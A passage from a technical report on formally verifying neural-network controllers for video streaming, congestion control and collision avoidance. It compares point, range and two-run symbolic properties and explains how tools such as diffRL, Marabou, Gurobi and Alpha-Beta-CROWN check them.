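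This is why the properties above describe such extreme situations. Both Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues say they chose cases for Pensieve in which the desirable action is clear. As a result, the ordinary conditions in between, where a controller probably spends most of its time, remain largely unchecked. Chaudhary and colleagues make the same criticism of Eliyahu and colleagues' properties. They add that the requirements in NN4SysBench, a set of benchmarks for neural networks in computer systems, are subjective, as its creators acknowledge.

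The lack of labels matters less for robustness checks, because the controller's own action at x₀ serves as the reference. But someone still has to decide which states to check and whether the reference action was sensible.

### Did the earlier studies check only points?

Zangooei and colleagues write that earlier work of this kind "can only check *point properties*", in which both the state and the reference action are constants. In their example for whiRL, Pensieve should not choose its highest bitrate if the buffer holds at most one segment and past throughput equals a low value set by the user. They call this one concrete point among all possible states.

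This description fits Dethise and colleagues' robustness checks, but not everything in the three studies. Eliyahu and colleagues' properties for Pensieve put one-sided limits on past download times. Their heavy-loss properties for Aurora allow infinitely many combinations of loss rates, and they say that whiRL can verify "non-local properties". The check of Custard and the proof about 1200 kbps also cover far more than the surroundings of one state.

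An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, is more careful. Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba (2023) write that previous methods analyse outputs in "a constrained subset of the input space", and object that these methods do not examine how input changes affect the output across the whole space. This objection applies to all three studies.

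It helps to separate three kinds of requirement:

| Kind | What the expert writes down | What can vary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point property | one input, ε and d | the inputs within ε of that input | Pensieve's decision in one recorded state withstands small errors |
| Fixed-output range property | a set of inputs and a set of allowed outputs | the input, anywhere in the set | Aurora lowers its rate whenever at least half of its packets are lost |
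| Comparison of two runs | how two inputs are related and how far their actions may differ | both inputs | Pensieve does not lower the bitrate when throughput rises |

The symbolic properties in this report compare two runs. The other two kinds, point properties and fixed-output range properties, are easy to confuse because running the network at x₀ turns a point property into a fixed-output range property. The allowed outputs of a point property come from the network, while an expert has to supply those of a fixed-output range property.

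A controller can pass a comparison of two runs and fail a fixed-output range property, or the reverse. A controller that always requests 300 kbps passes every comparison because its action never changes, but it fails the requirement to leave the lowest bitrate when downloads are fast. A controller that jumps between 750 and 4300 kbps under good conditions meets that requirement but fails a comparison of nearby inputs.

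Properties that fix the allowed outputs for a range of inputs are poorly suited to expressing a trend such as "more throughput should not lower the bitrate", because the forbidden bitrates depend on what the controller would have chosen at the lower throughput. An expert would have to divide the input space into regions and list the acceptable bitrates for each, which is close to writing the controller by hand.

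Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba also state that the earlier methods cannot check monotonicity or their form of robustness. This is true of the properties the three studies wrote down. It is less clear for the tools, because whiRL already joins several copies of a network and links their inputs through constraints, and comparing two runs requires much the same.

### Generating requirements from data

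Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the expert from this work. *AutoSpec* generates requirements from a dataset of inputs with correct outputs. It trains a decision tree, which splits the input space with one test at a time, such as whether throughput is above a certain value. Training selects splits that group examples with similar outputs. Each final part is a box in the input space, and the correct outputs of the examples inside it determine the allowed output range. For instance, if the correct output for every example with a nearly empty buffer and low throughput were 300 or 750 kbps, the requirement for that box would allow only these two bitrates.

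Jin and colleagues compare this with two simpler methods. A regular grid doesn't adapt to where the data lie and, like the tiling with boxes in the previous section, needs far too many cells when there are many inputs. Clustering groups similar inputs without using their labels, so a group can contain very different outputs and get a requirement that allows almost any output.

Jin and colleagues measure the quality of the generated requirements on data that was not used to generate them. Precision is the share of covered examples whose output falls in the allowed range. Recall compares the correctly covered examples with those that no box covers. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. Across four applications, they report an F1 score up to 53% higher than that of handwritten requirements. The gain over the best automatic alternative is up to 73% according to the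 abstract and 68% on average according to the introduction.

They also calculate a lower bound on each requirement's accuracy. With N examples, the true accuracy should fall below the measured one by no more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.55 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 97% would guarantee at least 96.45%.

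This guarantee is weaker than it looks. The formula assumes that someone fixed the requirement before seeing the data, but Jin and colleagues measure accuracy on the same examples from which they built the tree. Measuring it on a separate set of examples would solve this problem. They also count an example as an error only if it lies inside the box and has a forbidden output, so a box that contained 1% of the examples and was wrong about all of them would still have an accuracy of 99%. The bound describes how well the requirement matches the data, and a solver must check separately whether the controller meets the requirement.

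For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the main obstacle is finding a suitable source of labels. If the labels come from the controller's own decisions, the requirements describe what it already does, including its mistakes. Chaudhary and colleagues instead take them from the older, handwritten algorithms that the neural network is meant to replace. Their method, SpecTRA, uses recorded decisions of these algorithms and needs neither their source code nor the ability to run them.

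SpecTRA groups similar situations and draws a box around each group. It then allows every output that any of the older algorithms chose there. If one algorithm requested 750 kbps and another 1200 kbps, both are acceptable and the other four bitrates are not. Situations in which the algorithms together chose every possible output provide no information, so SpecTRA ignores them. Among the possible sets of boxes, it looks for one with a small total volume,

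the sum over all boxes of (r₁ − l₁) × (r₂ − l₂) × … × (rₙ − lₙ),

where lᵢ and rᵢ are the limits of a box for input i. The user sets three thresholds: the share of recorded situations that the boxes must cover together, the share that each box must cover, and the largest number of outputs that a box can allow.

SpecTRA keeps the boxes small because a larger box takes in more situations that nobody has recorded. The boxes can therefore cover a large share of the recordings but very little of the input space. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their requirements revealed unknown weaknesses in controllers for video streaming and congestion control. But they describe the requirements as guidance rather than strict rules, since a neural network that always imitated the older algorithms could never improve on them. Jin and colleagues also object that a new application may have no older algorithm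 to learn from.

Both methods produce fixed-output range properties. They can reduce the work of writing such properties, but they do not generate comparisons of two runs.

### What an expert still has to choose

A symbolic property specifies how an action should respond when a measurement changes, rather than which action is right in a given situation. Experts can often specify this response without knowing the right action. For example, it may be unclear whether 1200 or 1850 kbps is better at a given moment, but more throughput is hardly a reason to lower the bitrate.

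For a monotonicity property, the expert still has to choose the input feature, the expected direction of the trend, the perturbation bound ε, the tolerance d and the operational range of every input. A robustness property requires only the last three choices. Zangooei and colleagues argue that people who know the system can make these choices without deep knowledge of the network or its training.

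Some of Zangooei and colleagues' choices are as debatable as those in the earlier studies. For Pensieve, they set ε to 0.01 and d to three bitrate levels without deriving either number from measured noise or viewers' preferences. With this tolerance, a controller that dropped from 1850 to 750 kbps because throughput had risen slightly would pass, since the drop is only two levels. A stricter tolerance would catch this drop but might also flag harmless changes.

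The operational range requires choosing the most numbers. Pensieve's 25 inputs need 25 lower and 25 upper bounds, although the same bounds can serve every property. Reading the limits from a dataset, as Dethise and colleagues do, could provide a first version, but it would exclude conditions absent from the data. If an expert sets the range too narrowly, the proof will not cover some real situations.

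When the solver finds a violation, an expert also has to judge whether the counterexample matters. Zangooei and colleagues describe a controller that sets a sending rate from its last few bandwidth measurements. Normally, less bandwidth should mean a lower rate. But if the measurements before the latest one show a rising trend, the designer may accept a response that breaks this rule. The expert then has to add a condition that excludes such histories and run the query again.

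Symbolic properties save effort because fewer are needed. One trend can apply across the whole operational range, whereas a fixed-output range property covers one kind of situation. A single symbolic property is not necessarily quicker to write than one of Eliyahu and colleagues' properties for Aurora. Zangooei and colleagues argue that point properties require substantial manual effort, but they do not measure how long experts need for either approach, so the size of the saving in practice is unknown.

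They also propose automating part of the choice in future work, but report no experiment with this idea. Software could use recorded states to calculate the gradient of the controller's decision with respect to each input, which is the rate at which the decision changes as that input increases. If an input's gradient were almost always positive, or almost always negative, the software would suggest a monotonicity property for that input. A solver could then check whether the trend also holds outside the recordings.

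The method would need some adjustment for a controller like Pensieve. The chosen bitrate stays constant over regions of inputs and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The software would have to use the network's outputs before the argmax, for example by turning them into probabilities and computing the average bitrate.

A harder problem is that gradients describe the controller's actual behavior, which may be wrong. If Pensieve had learned to lower the bitrate as throughput rises, the software would suggest that trend as a requirement. If Pensieve responded correctly in half of the recorded states and wrongly in the other half, the gradient would have no consistent sign and the software would suggest nothing, even though a check would be especially useful there. An expert would therefore still have to confirm the direction of each suggested trend and add any that the software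 missed.

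## How can expected behaviour be stated for a whole range of states?

A symbolic property expresses an expectation, such as "more throughput should not lower the bitrate", as a formula. The formula compares the controller's actions in two related states and limits how much they may differ.

### Comparing two runs

Zangooei and colleagues give all symbolic properties the same form:

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in X and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ in each feature i.

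Here X is the operational range, a box with a lower and an upper bound for each input feature, and x is any state in it. The vector s is the shift from x to the second state, x + s. The bounds lᵢ and uᵢ limit the shift in feature i, and setting both to zero keeps that feature unchanged. π(x) and π(x + s) are the actions in the two states, written as numbers. The function f measures the unwanted change between these actions, and the tolerance d limits that change.

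Suppose Pensieve requests 1850 kbps when the latest throughput is 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 300 kbps when it is 0.41 and all other measurements are the same. If higher throughput should never lead to a lower bitrate, at least one of these decisions must be wrong. An engineer can conclude this by comparing the two decisions, without knowing which is wrong or specifying the correct bitrate for either state.

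A point property is the special case where X contains only one state, x₀. When X is a range, the reference action varies from state to state, and the expert no longer has to pick individual states.

The formula bounds x and s but not x + s, so the second state can lie slightly outside the operational range. For example, if the lowest possible throughput is 0, a downward shift can make it negative. A proof remains valid because it covers more pairs than necessary. A counterexample with negative throughput would be meaningless, but an expert could exclude it by also bounding x + s.

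### Robustness and monotonicity

Zangooei and colleagues concentrate on two kinds of symbolic property. *Robustness* means that small disturbances do not change the action much. *Monotonicity* means that the action follows a trend, such as a higher bitrate for more throughput. Both follow from the general form through the choice of shift and of f:

| Property | Allowed shift | Unwanted change f |
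|---|---|---|
| Robustness | every feature moves by at most ε, up or down | absolute value of π(x) − π(x + s) |
| Action should rise with feature i | feature i moves up by at most ε, the others stay fixed | π(x) − π(x + s) |
| Action should fall as feature i rises | feature i moves up by at most ε, the others stay fixed | π(x + s) − π(x) |

The paper's formula for a rising trend has the wrong sign. It is printed as f(y, z) = z − y, where y is the action at x and z is the action at x + s, so it limits how far the action may *rise*. If a little more throughput made Pensieve drop five levels, from 4300 to 300 kbps, the printed formula would give −5 and the controller would pass. The corrected form in the table gives 5. Other parts of the paper confirm the correction. The section on Aurora, the sending-rate controller, subtracts the second action from the first, and the property for Pensieve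 counts a *decrease* in bitrate as the violation. The earlier 2023 workshop paper by Zangooei and colleagues also has the right direction, since it requires the action at the higher input to be equal or greater.

### What ε and d mean

Zangooei and colleagues name variable timing and limited measurement precision as two sources of the disturbances that ε represents in a robustness property. The same ε applies to every feature, so its meaning depends on how the designers scaled the inputs. In CMARS, which allocates radio capacity, every input runs from 0 to 1. If one of these inputs counts up to 30 radio blocks, one block more or less changes it by about 0.033, so a check with ε = 0.01 never compares two different whole numbers of blocks. The general form allows a separate bound for each feature, which would solve this problem.

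The formula accepts a change of exactly the tolerance d, but the queries for Pensieve treat it as a violation. With d = 3, the forbidden combinations include 1850 kbps followed by 300 kbps, which are three levels apart, so the check allows changes of up to two levels.

Levels are a rough measure, because Pensieve's bitrates are unevenly spaced. A drop of 2450 kbps, from 4300 to 1850, spans two levels and passes, while a drop of only 1550 kbps, from 1850 to 300, spans three and fails. An expert who cared more about the size of the drop could write the actions in kbps instead.

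A controller can violate a robustness property however small ε is. Where regions of states with different actions share a border, states on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close together. A controller with a direct border between its 4300 and 300 kbps regions inside its operational range therefore fails for every positive ε. If every border separates actions at most two levels apart, a violation with d = 3 requires a single shift that crosses several borders or passes a point where several regions meet.

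### How small steps add up

A monotonicity check that covers only shifts of up to ε can establish monotonicity over the whole range. Suppose a proof shows that the bitrate never drops when throughput rises by up to 0.01 (d = 0 in the formula). We can go from a throughput of 0.20 to 0.90 in 70 steps of 0.01 while keeping the other measurements fixed. Every intermediate state lies in X, because X is a box. The bitrate does not drop in any step, so it cannot be lower at 0.90 than at 0.20. The same argument works for any two throughputs in the range and any positive ε.

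This argument becomes much weaker once the property allows some drop. If a is the largest drop allowed in one step, a rise of size Δ takes Δ/ε steps, rounded up, and the total drop can be as large as

a × ⌈Δ/ε⌉.

For ε = 0.01 and an allowed drop of two levels, this limits the drop to four levels for a rise of 0.02. For larger rises the limit is at least six levels, but Pensieve can drop by only five, so the proof no longer rules anything out.

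A made-up controller shows how bad this can get. It looks only at the latest throughput and requests

- 4300 kbps below 0.50,
- 1850 kbps from 0.50 to 0.52,
- 750 kbps from 0.52 to 0.54,
- 300 kbps above 0.54.

Two states whose throughputs differ by at most 0.01 can be separated by at most one of these switches, and no switch is larger than two levels. The controller therefore passes the monotonicity check with ε = 0.01 and d = 3, even though it requests the highest bitrate on slow networks and the lowest on fast ones. It also passes the robustness check with the same values.

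Zangooei and colleagues include the tolerance so that small, valid fluctuations do not count as violations. An expert can keep the tolerance and increase ε. With a larger ε, a sound controller may fail a robustness property, just as it may fail a point property. Monotonicity is different because a large rise in throughput is no better reason to lower the bitrate than a small one. If ε spans the feature's whole range, d limits the drop over any rise, and the made-up controller fails. The 2023 definition set no limit on the step and allowed no drop. However, a larger ε gives the solver more pairs to search.

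Like the tiling with boxes, a robustness property needs some tolerance, because its steps also add up, and without tolerance only a constant controller could pass.

### Controllers that pass without being useful

Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a controller that always takes the same action satisfies every robustness and monotonicity property. They recommend these properties as safety checks for controllers that already earn good rewards in training, and argue that violations often indicate training problems such as overfitting.

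Good rewards rule out a controller that is constant everywhere. But a controller could still earn high rewards and pass the comparisons if it performs well in the conditions it met in training and gradually settles on a poor but constant action in all others.

Less extreme faults can pass too. Pensieve avoided two bitrates, 1200 and 2850 kbps. The remaining ones are 300, 750, 1850 and 4300 kbps, each at most two levels from the next. A controller that moved between neighbours on this shorter list could pass with d = 3, but with d = 2 each switch between 750 and 1850 kbps would be a violation.

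Ordinary tests can fill part of this gap, especially when the proof allows no drop in bitrate. If a test shows that Pensieve requests 1850 kbps in some state, monotonicity guarantees that it requests at least 1850 kbps in every state with higher throughput and otherwise identical measurements. The expert has to judge only the tested action, and the proof extends that judgement to those states.

### Joint changes, histories and baselines

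The general form also covers shifts in several features at once. Zangooei and colleagues give the example of a congestion controller, which should reduce the amount of data it has in transit when packet loss and latency both rise. If separate proofs show that neither rise alone increases this amount, the joint property follows, because we can apply the two shifts one after the other. But if each proof allows an increase of two levels, the two rises together could increase the amount by four, so the joint property needs its own check.

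Joint shifts could also make Pensieve's monotonicity property more realistic. The property raises a throughput measurement without changing the download times, although a segment of the same size would have arrived sooner at the higher throughput. An expert could let throughput rise while download time falls, though this would only approximate the exact relation between them.

When the input contains a history, an expert can exclude certain trends. In the sending-rate example from the previous section, the designer accepts an exception when all of the last k bandwidth measurements except the latest, x₁, were rising, that is, when xₖ < xₖ₋₁ < … < x₂. The property excludes this case by requiring at least one of these inequalities to fail. With four measurements of equal range, this removes one sixth of the input space, because three numbers have six possible orders. With eight measurements,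 it removes only 1/5,040. A history that rises except for one tiny dip is not excluded, so the expert may have to refine the condition after seeing a counterexample.

A designer can also compare the neural network with a safe baseline controller, rather than with itself, and search for states in which their actions differ greatly. This would expose a constant controller, unless the baseline is also constant. But an improvement over the baseline also counts as a difference, a weakness shared by requirements learned from older algorithms.

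For Aurora, whether an action raises or lowers the sending rate matters more than how much the action changes. Actions of 0.9 and 0.3 both raise the rate, but a change from 0.1 to −0.1 turns an increase into a decrease. Zangooei and colleagues want to find cases where the average action is at least a chosen threshold μ in one run and at most −μ in the other. They express this by requiring the first average action to be at least μ and the two to differ by more than a tolerance of 2μ. This condition also admits average actions of 5μ and 2μ, which both raise the rate. Bounding each average action separately excludes such cases.

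### Range rules for collision avoidance

Requirements over ranges of inputs are older than symbolic properties for network controllers. In their 2017 work on ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules that each cover a region of states. Each network in this system takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and selects one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

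One rule forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying fast. The solver proved this rule for all 42 networks to which it applied. Another rule, applied to one network, forbids strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically. It covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and the full range of speeds. The solver reached its time limit on this rule.

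All ten are fixed-output range properties, since they name the acceptable advisories or limit their scores. Katz and colleagues could base them on ACAS Xu's existing table of more than 2 gigabytes, which assigned an advisory to each situation. The networks were a compact replacement for this table. When the solver found a violation of one property, the researchers could confirm that the network disagreed with the table. Controllers trained only on rewards have no such table.

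Even with a table, a rule can be too strict. Thirty-five networks violated the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advisory for a distant, slow aircraft. Katz and colleagues later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

### From global robustness to two-run properties

In the same work, Katz and colleagues already compared two runs over a whole range of inputs. They placed two copies of a network side by side, gave them nearby inputs, and required similar outputs. They called this property global adversarial robustness and managed to prove it only for small networks.

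In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues gave a fuller definition, which requires each label's score to change by less than a set amount between any two inputs in a region D that are at most a distance δ apart. They saw two advantages over checks at fixed inputs. First, one query can cover infinitely many inputs, without a separate distance having to be chosen for each. Second, inputs near the border between two labels cause less trouble, because the scores only have to be similar, even if the label changes.

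The obstacle was computing time. A small neighbourhood lets the solver determine in advance whether many of the ReLU nodes are active, but a large region leaves more of them undetermined, and the second copy doubles the number of nodes. Their solver could check several hundred nodes around a fixed input, but only a few dozen for global robustness. They therefore recommended a compromise for the time being: fixing one input and limiting how far the scores may change around it. Even one such check on an ACAS Xu network took more than ten hours when run sequentially.

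Limits on scores do not translate directly into limits on actions. Suppose the scores for 4300 and 300 kbps are 2.1 and 2.0, and all others are lower. If the score for 300 kbps rises to 2.2, the requested bitrate drops by five levels, although no score has changed by more than 0.2. Conversely, adding 10 to every score leaves the action the same. Zangooei and colleagues raise a similar objection to Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a network's outputs can change relative to its inputs.

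Computer scientists had studied requirements on two runs long before neural network verification. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) describe this background in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. A *hyperproperty* relates several runs of a program, and a *2-safety property* relates two. Many security requirements are 2-safety properties. For example, two runs that differ only in a secret password should produce the same public output. Finding a violation requires comparing both runs, because each output may look harmless on its own. The standard technique, self-composition, joins two copies of the program into one so that an ordinary verification tool can examine both runs together. For a neural network, this means duplicating its nodes and connections.

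Athavale and colleagues also address a problem with strict global robustness, which counts every switch between labels as a violation. They require two nearby inputs to have the same label only if the network's confidence in at least one of them exceeds a threshold, where confidence is the highest probability the network assigns to any label. This allows the label to change at a border where confidence is low. Other researchers avoid the problem by adding a "don't know" label for uncertain inputs, or by comparing only inputs that share the same categories.

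These solutions suit classifiers better than deployed controllers. A video player requests the bitrate with the highest score, however small the margin, so a drop from 4300 to 300 kbps harms the viewer even when the network's confidence is low. A tolerance measured in action levels addresses this harm directly, but a classifier with unordered labels has no comparable measure.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) expresses global monotonicity, two versions of global robustness, Lipschitz continuity and a form of fairness as hyperproperties. It uses small auxiliary networks to describe which inputs to compare and which outputs to accept, so existing verifiers can check these properties. Li and colleagues instead estimate global robustness statistically, as a function of the size of the disturbance. By 2026, researchers were developing dedicated solver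 methods for comparing several runs, including the branch-and-bound and differential zonotope methods described earlier.

### What was new for controllers

Comparing two copies and global monotonicity were both used before they were applied to network controllers. The related-work section of Zangooei and colleagues' 2026 paper does not discuss hyperproperties or the earlier definitions of global robustness, which makes the approach look newer than it is.

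In the 2023 workshop paper, Zangooei and colleagues focused on controllers that choose from an ordered list of numbers, which they say earlier work had not studied systematically. They compared the chosen actions themselves, after the argmax. Operators care about the chosen bitrate or number of radio blocks. These values are ordered, so "higher" and "two levels apart" both have a clear meaning.

The 2026 paper expresses robustness and monotonicity in one general form, adds a tolerance and a limited step to monotonicity, and extends the approach to continuous actions such as Aurora's. It also splits each property for a discrete controller into queries that several existing solvers can answer. The approach still depends on the actions having an order. When a controller chooses among unrelated options, such as which server should handle a request, there is no natural measure of distance between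 choices. Zangooei and colleagues leave such controllers to future work.

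## How does a solver check a symbolic property?

When an expert forbids one known action, such as 4300 kbps for Pensieve, five inequalities on the outputs are enough to search for a violation. A symbolic property does not specify an action. Both the state x and the shifted state x + s are free, so the controller could choose any of the six bitrates in either state, and the expert cannot tell in advance which inequalities to write.

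The property therefore depends on the argmax, which most verification tools do not accept as a constraint. They accept linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, plus the ReLU nodes inside the network. An argmax over M outputs splits the search into M cases, one for each output that could be the largest. Two runs of the network give M² combinations, or 36 for Pensieve and 900 for the 30-action version of CMARS, the controller for radio capacity.

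### Argmax as a set of integer constraints

In their 2023 workshop paper, Zangooei and colleagues left these cases to the solver. They wrote the argmax as part of a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with only linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the outputs y₁ to y_M all lie between −B and B. The encoding adds a number m for the highest output, a switch qᵢ for each output that is either 0 or 1, and a whole number t for the position of the chosen action:

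- m ≥ yᵢ for every i
- m ≤ yᵢ + 2B(1 − qᵢ) for every i
- q₁ + q₂ + … + q_M = 1
- t = 1·q₁ + 2·q₂ + … + M·q_M

With the six Pensieve outputs from the first section (0.2, 0.9, 2.1, 2.0, 0.4 and −1.3) and B = 3, the first condition requires m ≥ 2.1. If the third switch is on, the second condition requires m ≤ 2.1, so m is 2.1 and t is 3. If the fourth switch were on instead, m would have to be at most 2.0, which contradicts the first condition. When a switch is off, the second condition adds 6 to that output, so it has no effect. Each of the two runs gets its own set of these constraints, and a drop in the action becomes the linear condition t₂ ≤ t₁ − 1.

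Two specialised verification tools, Marabou and CROWN, had no way to enter the binary and integer variables that this encoding needs, so Zangooei and colleagues used Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation program. A query took 0.87 seconds on a CMARS network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but the time rose to hours with more neurons per layer.

The number of switches helps explain this. Each ReLU node also needs a switch, because it is either active or inactive. Two copies of the small network have 128 ReLU nodes, so they need 128 switches. The two argmaxes add another 30 if the network had 15 actions, as the paper's wording suggests. The larger Pensieve network would need about 1,800 switches.

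### One query per forbidden pair

The 2026 paper by Zangooei and colleagues takes the argmax cases out of the solver. Their tool, diffRL, reads a trained network, the operational range of each input and a property, and then works in four steps:

1. It makes two copies of the network. The first receives x and the second receives x + s.
2. It lists every pair of actions (i, j) that would violate the property if the first copy chose i and the second chose j.
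3. It writes one query for each forbidden pair.
4. It sends the queries to one or more solvers and combines the answers.

Write L¹ for the outputs of the first copy and L² for those of the second. The query for the pair (i, j) is then

do x in X and s within its bounds exist such that L¹ₜ ≤ L¹ᵢ for every t ≠ i, and L²ₜ ≤ L²ⱼ for every t ≠ j?

Because i and j are now fixed, each argmax again reduces to linear inequalities. A query for Pensieve has ten of these inequalities, five for each copy. The inputs can still take any value in their ranges.

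The property fails exactly when at least one query is satisfiable. For any x and s, the first run ends in some action i and the second in some action j, so every comparison belongs to one of the M² pairs. If a comparison violates the property, its pair is on the forbidden list, and x and s satisfy that pair's query. Conversely, any x and s that satisfy a query give a comparison that ends in a forbidden pair. One SAT result is therefore enough to refute the property, while proving it requires UNSAT for every query. If some queries time out and all the others return UNSAT, the property remains undecided.

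A tool that accepts only one network needs the two copies merged into one. This is simple for a ReLU network. If the first layer computes Wx + B, the second copy's first layer computes

W(x + s) + B = Wx + Ws + B,

so a merged network can take x and s as its inputs. The remaining layers run side by side with no connections between them. For the larger Pensieve network, the result has 12 outputs and 1,792 ReLU nodes.

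### Counting the queries

For a monotonicity property, a pair is forbidden if the action moves in the wrong direction by at least the tolerance d. Among M ordered actions, M − k pairs are exactly k levels apart in that direction. Adding these up from k = d to k = M − 1 gives

(M − d) + (M − d − 1) + … + 1 = (M − d)(M − d + 1) / 2.

A robustness property forbids changes in both directions, which doubles the number.

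| Controller | Actions M | Tolerance d | Monotonicity queries | Robustness queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| CMARS, small | 15 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| CMARS, large | 30 | 16 | 105 | 210 |

These match the counts that Zangooei and colleagues report and confirm that diffRL treats a change of exactly d as a violation. The rule in the paper's text, a change of *more than* d levels, would give only 3, 21 and 91 monotonicity queries. For Pensieve, the six forbidden pairs are the drops of three levels or more:

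- from 1850 to 300 kbps
- from 2850 to 300 or 750 kbps
- from 4300 to 300, 750 or 1200 kbps

One of the CMARS counterexamples, with d = 8, is likewise a change of exactly 8, from 9 resource units to 1.

By the same formula, a stricter tolerance of d = 1 would raise the number of monotonicity queries for the large CMARS network from 105 to 435. Zangooei and colleagues stop each query after 600 seconds, so one solver could take up to 17.5 hours to run 105 queries and up to about three days to run 435. The queries are independent, so they can be split across several machines.

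Solving a separate query for each pair also shows which changes of action are possible. A single query with all 105 pairs as alternatives would return one counterexample, and the user would learn nothing about the other 104.

### The three-action controller as a query

The three-action controller from the section on fixed inputs has a narrow fault that nine point checks missed. Its action should rise with its single input x. With M = 3 and d = 2, the formula gives one forbidden pair, (2, 0), a drop from high quality to low. The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 and an s between 0 and 0.01 such that

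- L₂ is at least as large as L₀ and L₁ at x, and
- L₀ is at least as large as L₁ and L₂ at x + s.

The values x = 0.72 and s = 0.01 satisfy it. At 0.72 the outputs are −0.42, 0 and 0.12, so the controller selects action 2. At 0.73 they are 0.57, 0 and 0.13, so it selects action 0. The expert supplied only the range, the direction of the trend, ε and d, and did not have to guess where the fault might be.

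If we remove the spike that causes the fault, L₀ becomes 0.3 − x everywhere, and the same query has a short proof of UNSAT. Action 2 can win at x only if x ≥ 0.6, and action 0 can win at x + s only if x + s ≤ 0.3. Since s is not negative, no x meets both conditions, so the proof covers every pair of inputs.

### Ties and the edge of the range

The inequalities in the query allow ties. If two outputs are equally high, either can count as the winner in the query, whereas a deployed controller always picks one of them, usually the first. If a network's outputs are always equal, every forbidden pair is feasible in the query, even though the deployed controller never changes its action. Zangooei and colleagues call their decomposition "logically exact", which is true except for ties.

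An UNSAT answer holds however ties are broken. A SAT answer may depend on a tie, so it needs to be checked by running the deployed software on both inputs and comparing the actions. Strict inequalities would remove this problem, but some tools do not support them.

The query allows x + s to fall slightly outside the operational range, as does the general form of a symbolic property. Adding linear conditions that keep x + s inside the range would also halve the number of robustness queries. If the actions at x and x + s are i and j, then starting at x + s and shifting by −s gives j and i. If both states must lie in the same range, the queries for (i, j) and (j, i) therefore have the same answer, so Pensieve would need 6 robustness queries instead of 12.

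### How the solvers search

Zangooei and colleagues use three solvers that work in different ways, but all three have to deal with the ReLU nodes. In the three-action controller, for example, the spike comes from three ReLU nodes, which become active at 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. Two copies of the controller therefore contain six of these nodes, each either active or inactive, which makes 64 combinations. Most of them cannot occur, since an input above 0.74 is also above 0.72.

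Marabou is a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique that combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. It gradually decides which nodes are active and drops a combination when the linear conditions that follow from it cannot all hold. Suppose all three nodes are inactive in the first copy and only the node at 0.72 is active in the second. Writing z for x + s, the query shrinks to

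0.6 ≤ x ≤ 0.72, 0.72 ≤ z ≤ 0.73, 99z − 71.7 ≥ z − 0.6 and 0 ≤ z − x ≤ 0.01.

The third condition requires z to be at least about 0.7255. Since x = 0.72 and z = 0.73 meet all the conditions, Marabou could stop here and return SAT. Marabou can also divide a query into independent parts and work on them in parallel, which is how Zangooei and colleagues used it.

Gurobi instead solves the mixed-integer program. The 2023 paper writes the weighted sum that enters a ReLU node as y − r, where neither y nor r can be negative, and a binary switch forces one of them to be zero. The node is active and outputs y when r is zero, and it is inactive when y is zero. Solvers of this type usually first let the switches take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the answer is UNSAT. Otherwise the solver sets a switch to 0 in one branch and to 1 in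 another, and repeats the process in each.

The relaxed problem can be far from the real one when the input range is wide. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the sum entering the node at 0.72 runs from −0.72 to 0.28. The best linear upper limit on the node's output is then 0.28x, which allows an output of 0.14 at x = 0.5, where the true output is 0. The network multiplies this node's output by 100, so the error in L₀ can reach 14. On a range from 0 to 0.7, all three nodes are certain to be inactive in both copies, so they need no switches. Before calling Gurobi, Zangooei and colleagues compute bounds for every node and remove the switches for nodes whose state is certain.

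Alpha-Beta-CROWN uses *bound propagation* with *branch and bound*. Bound propagation takes a box of inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits that the outputs cannot exceed. If these limits rule out the forbidden pair, the solver discards the box. Otherwise it splits the problem and tries again on the smaller parts. A version that always halves the range of x and tests the midpoint of each remaining box with s = 0.01 would proceed like this:

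| Range of x | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | discarded: L₂ is at most −0.1, so action 2 cannot win at x |
| 0.75 to 1 | discarded: the three ReLU terms cancel, so L₀ is negative at x + s |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | discarded: the spike is out of reach, so L₀ is negative at x + s |
| 0.625 to 0.6875 | discarded for the same reason |
| 0.6875 to 0.75 | violation found at the midpoint, x = 0.71875 |

The row from 0.75 to 1 shows why good bounds matter. If the solver kept only a lowest and a highest value for each node, its bounds would not account for the three terms cancelling. Its upper bound on L₀ would be 51.55, and it would have to keep splitting. CROWN-type methods use linear formulas in x and s as bounds, so they account for the cancellation.

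The same feature helps with two-run properties in general. Suppose a network returns its input, and two copies of it receive x and x + s, where x lies between 0 and 1 and s lies between 0 and 0.01. Separate bounds on the two outputs only limit their difference to between −1 and 1.01. Writing both outputs as formulas in x and s shows that the difference is exactly s.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reproduces the developers' description of Alpha-Beta-CROWN. The program tightens its linear bounds by gradient ascent, which it runs on graphics processors. It can split either the input range or the states of ReLU nodes.

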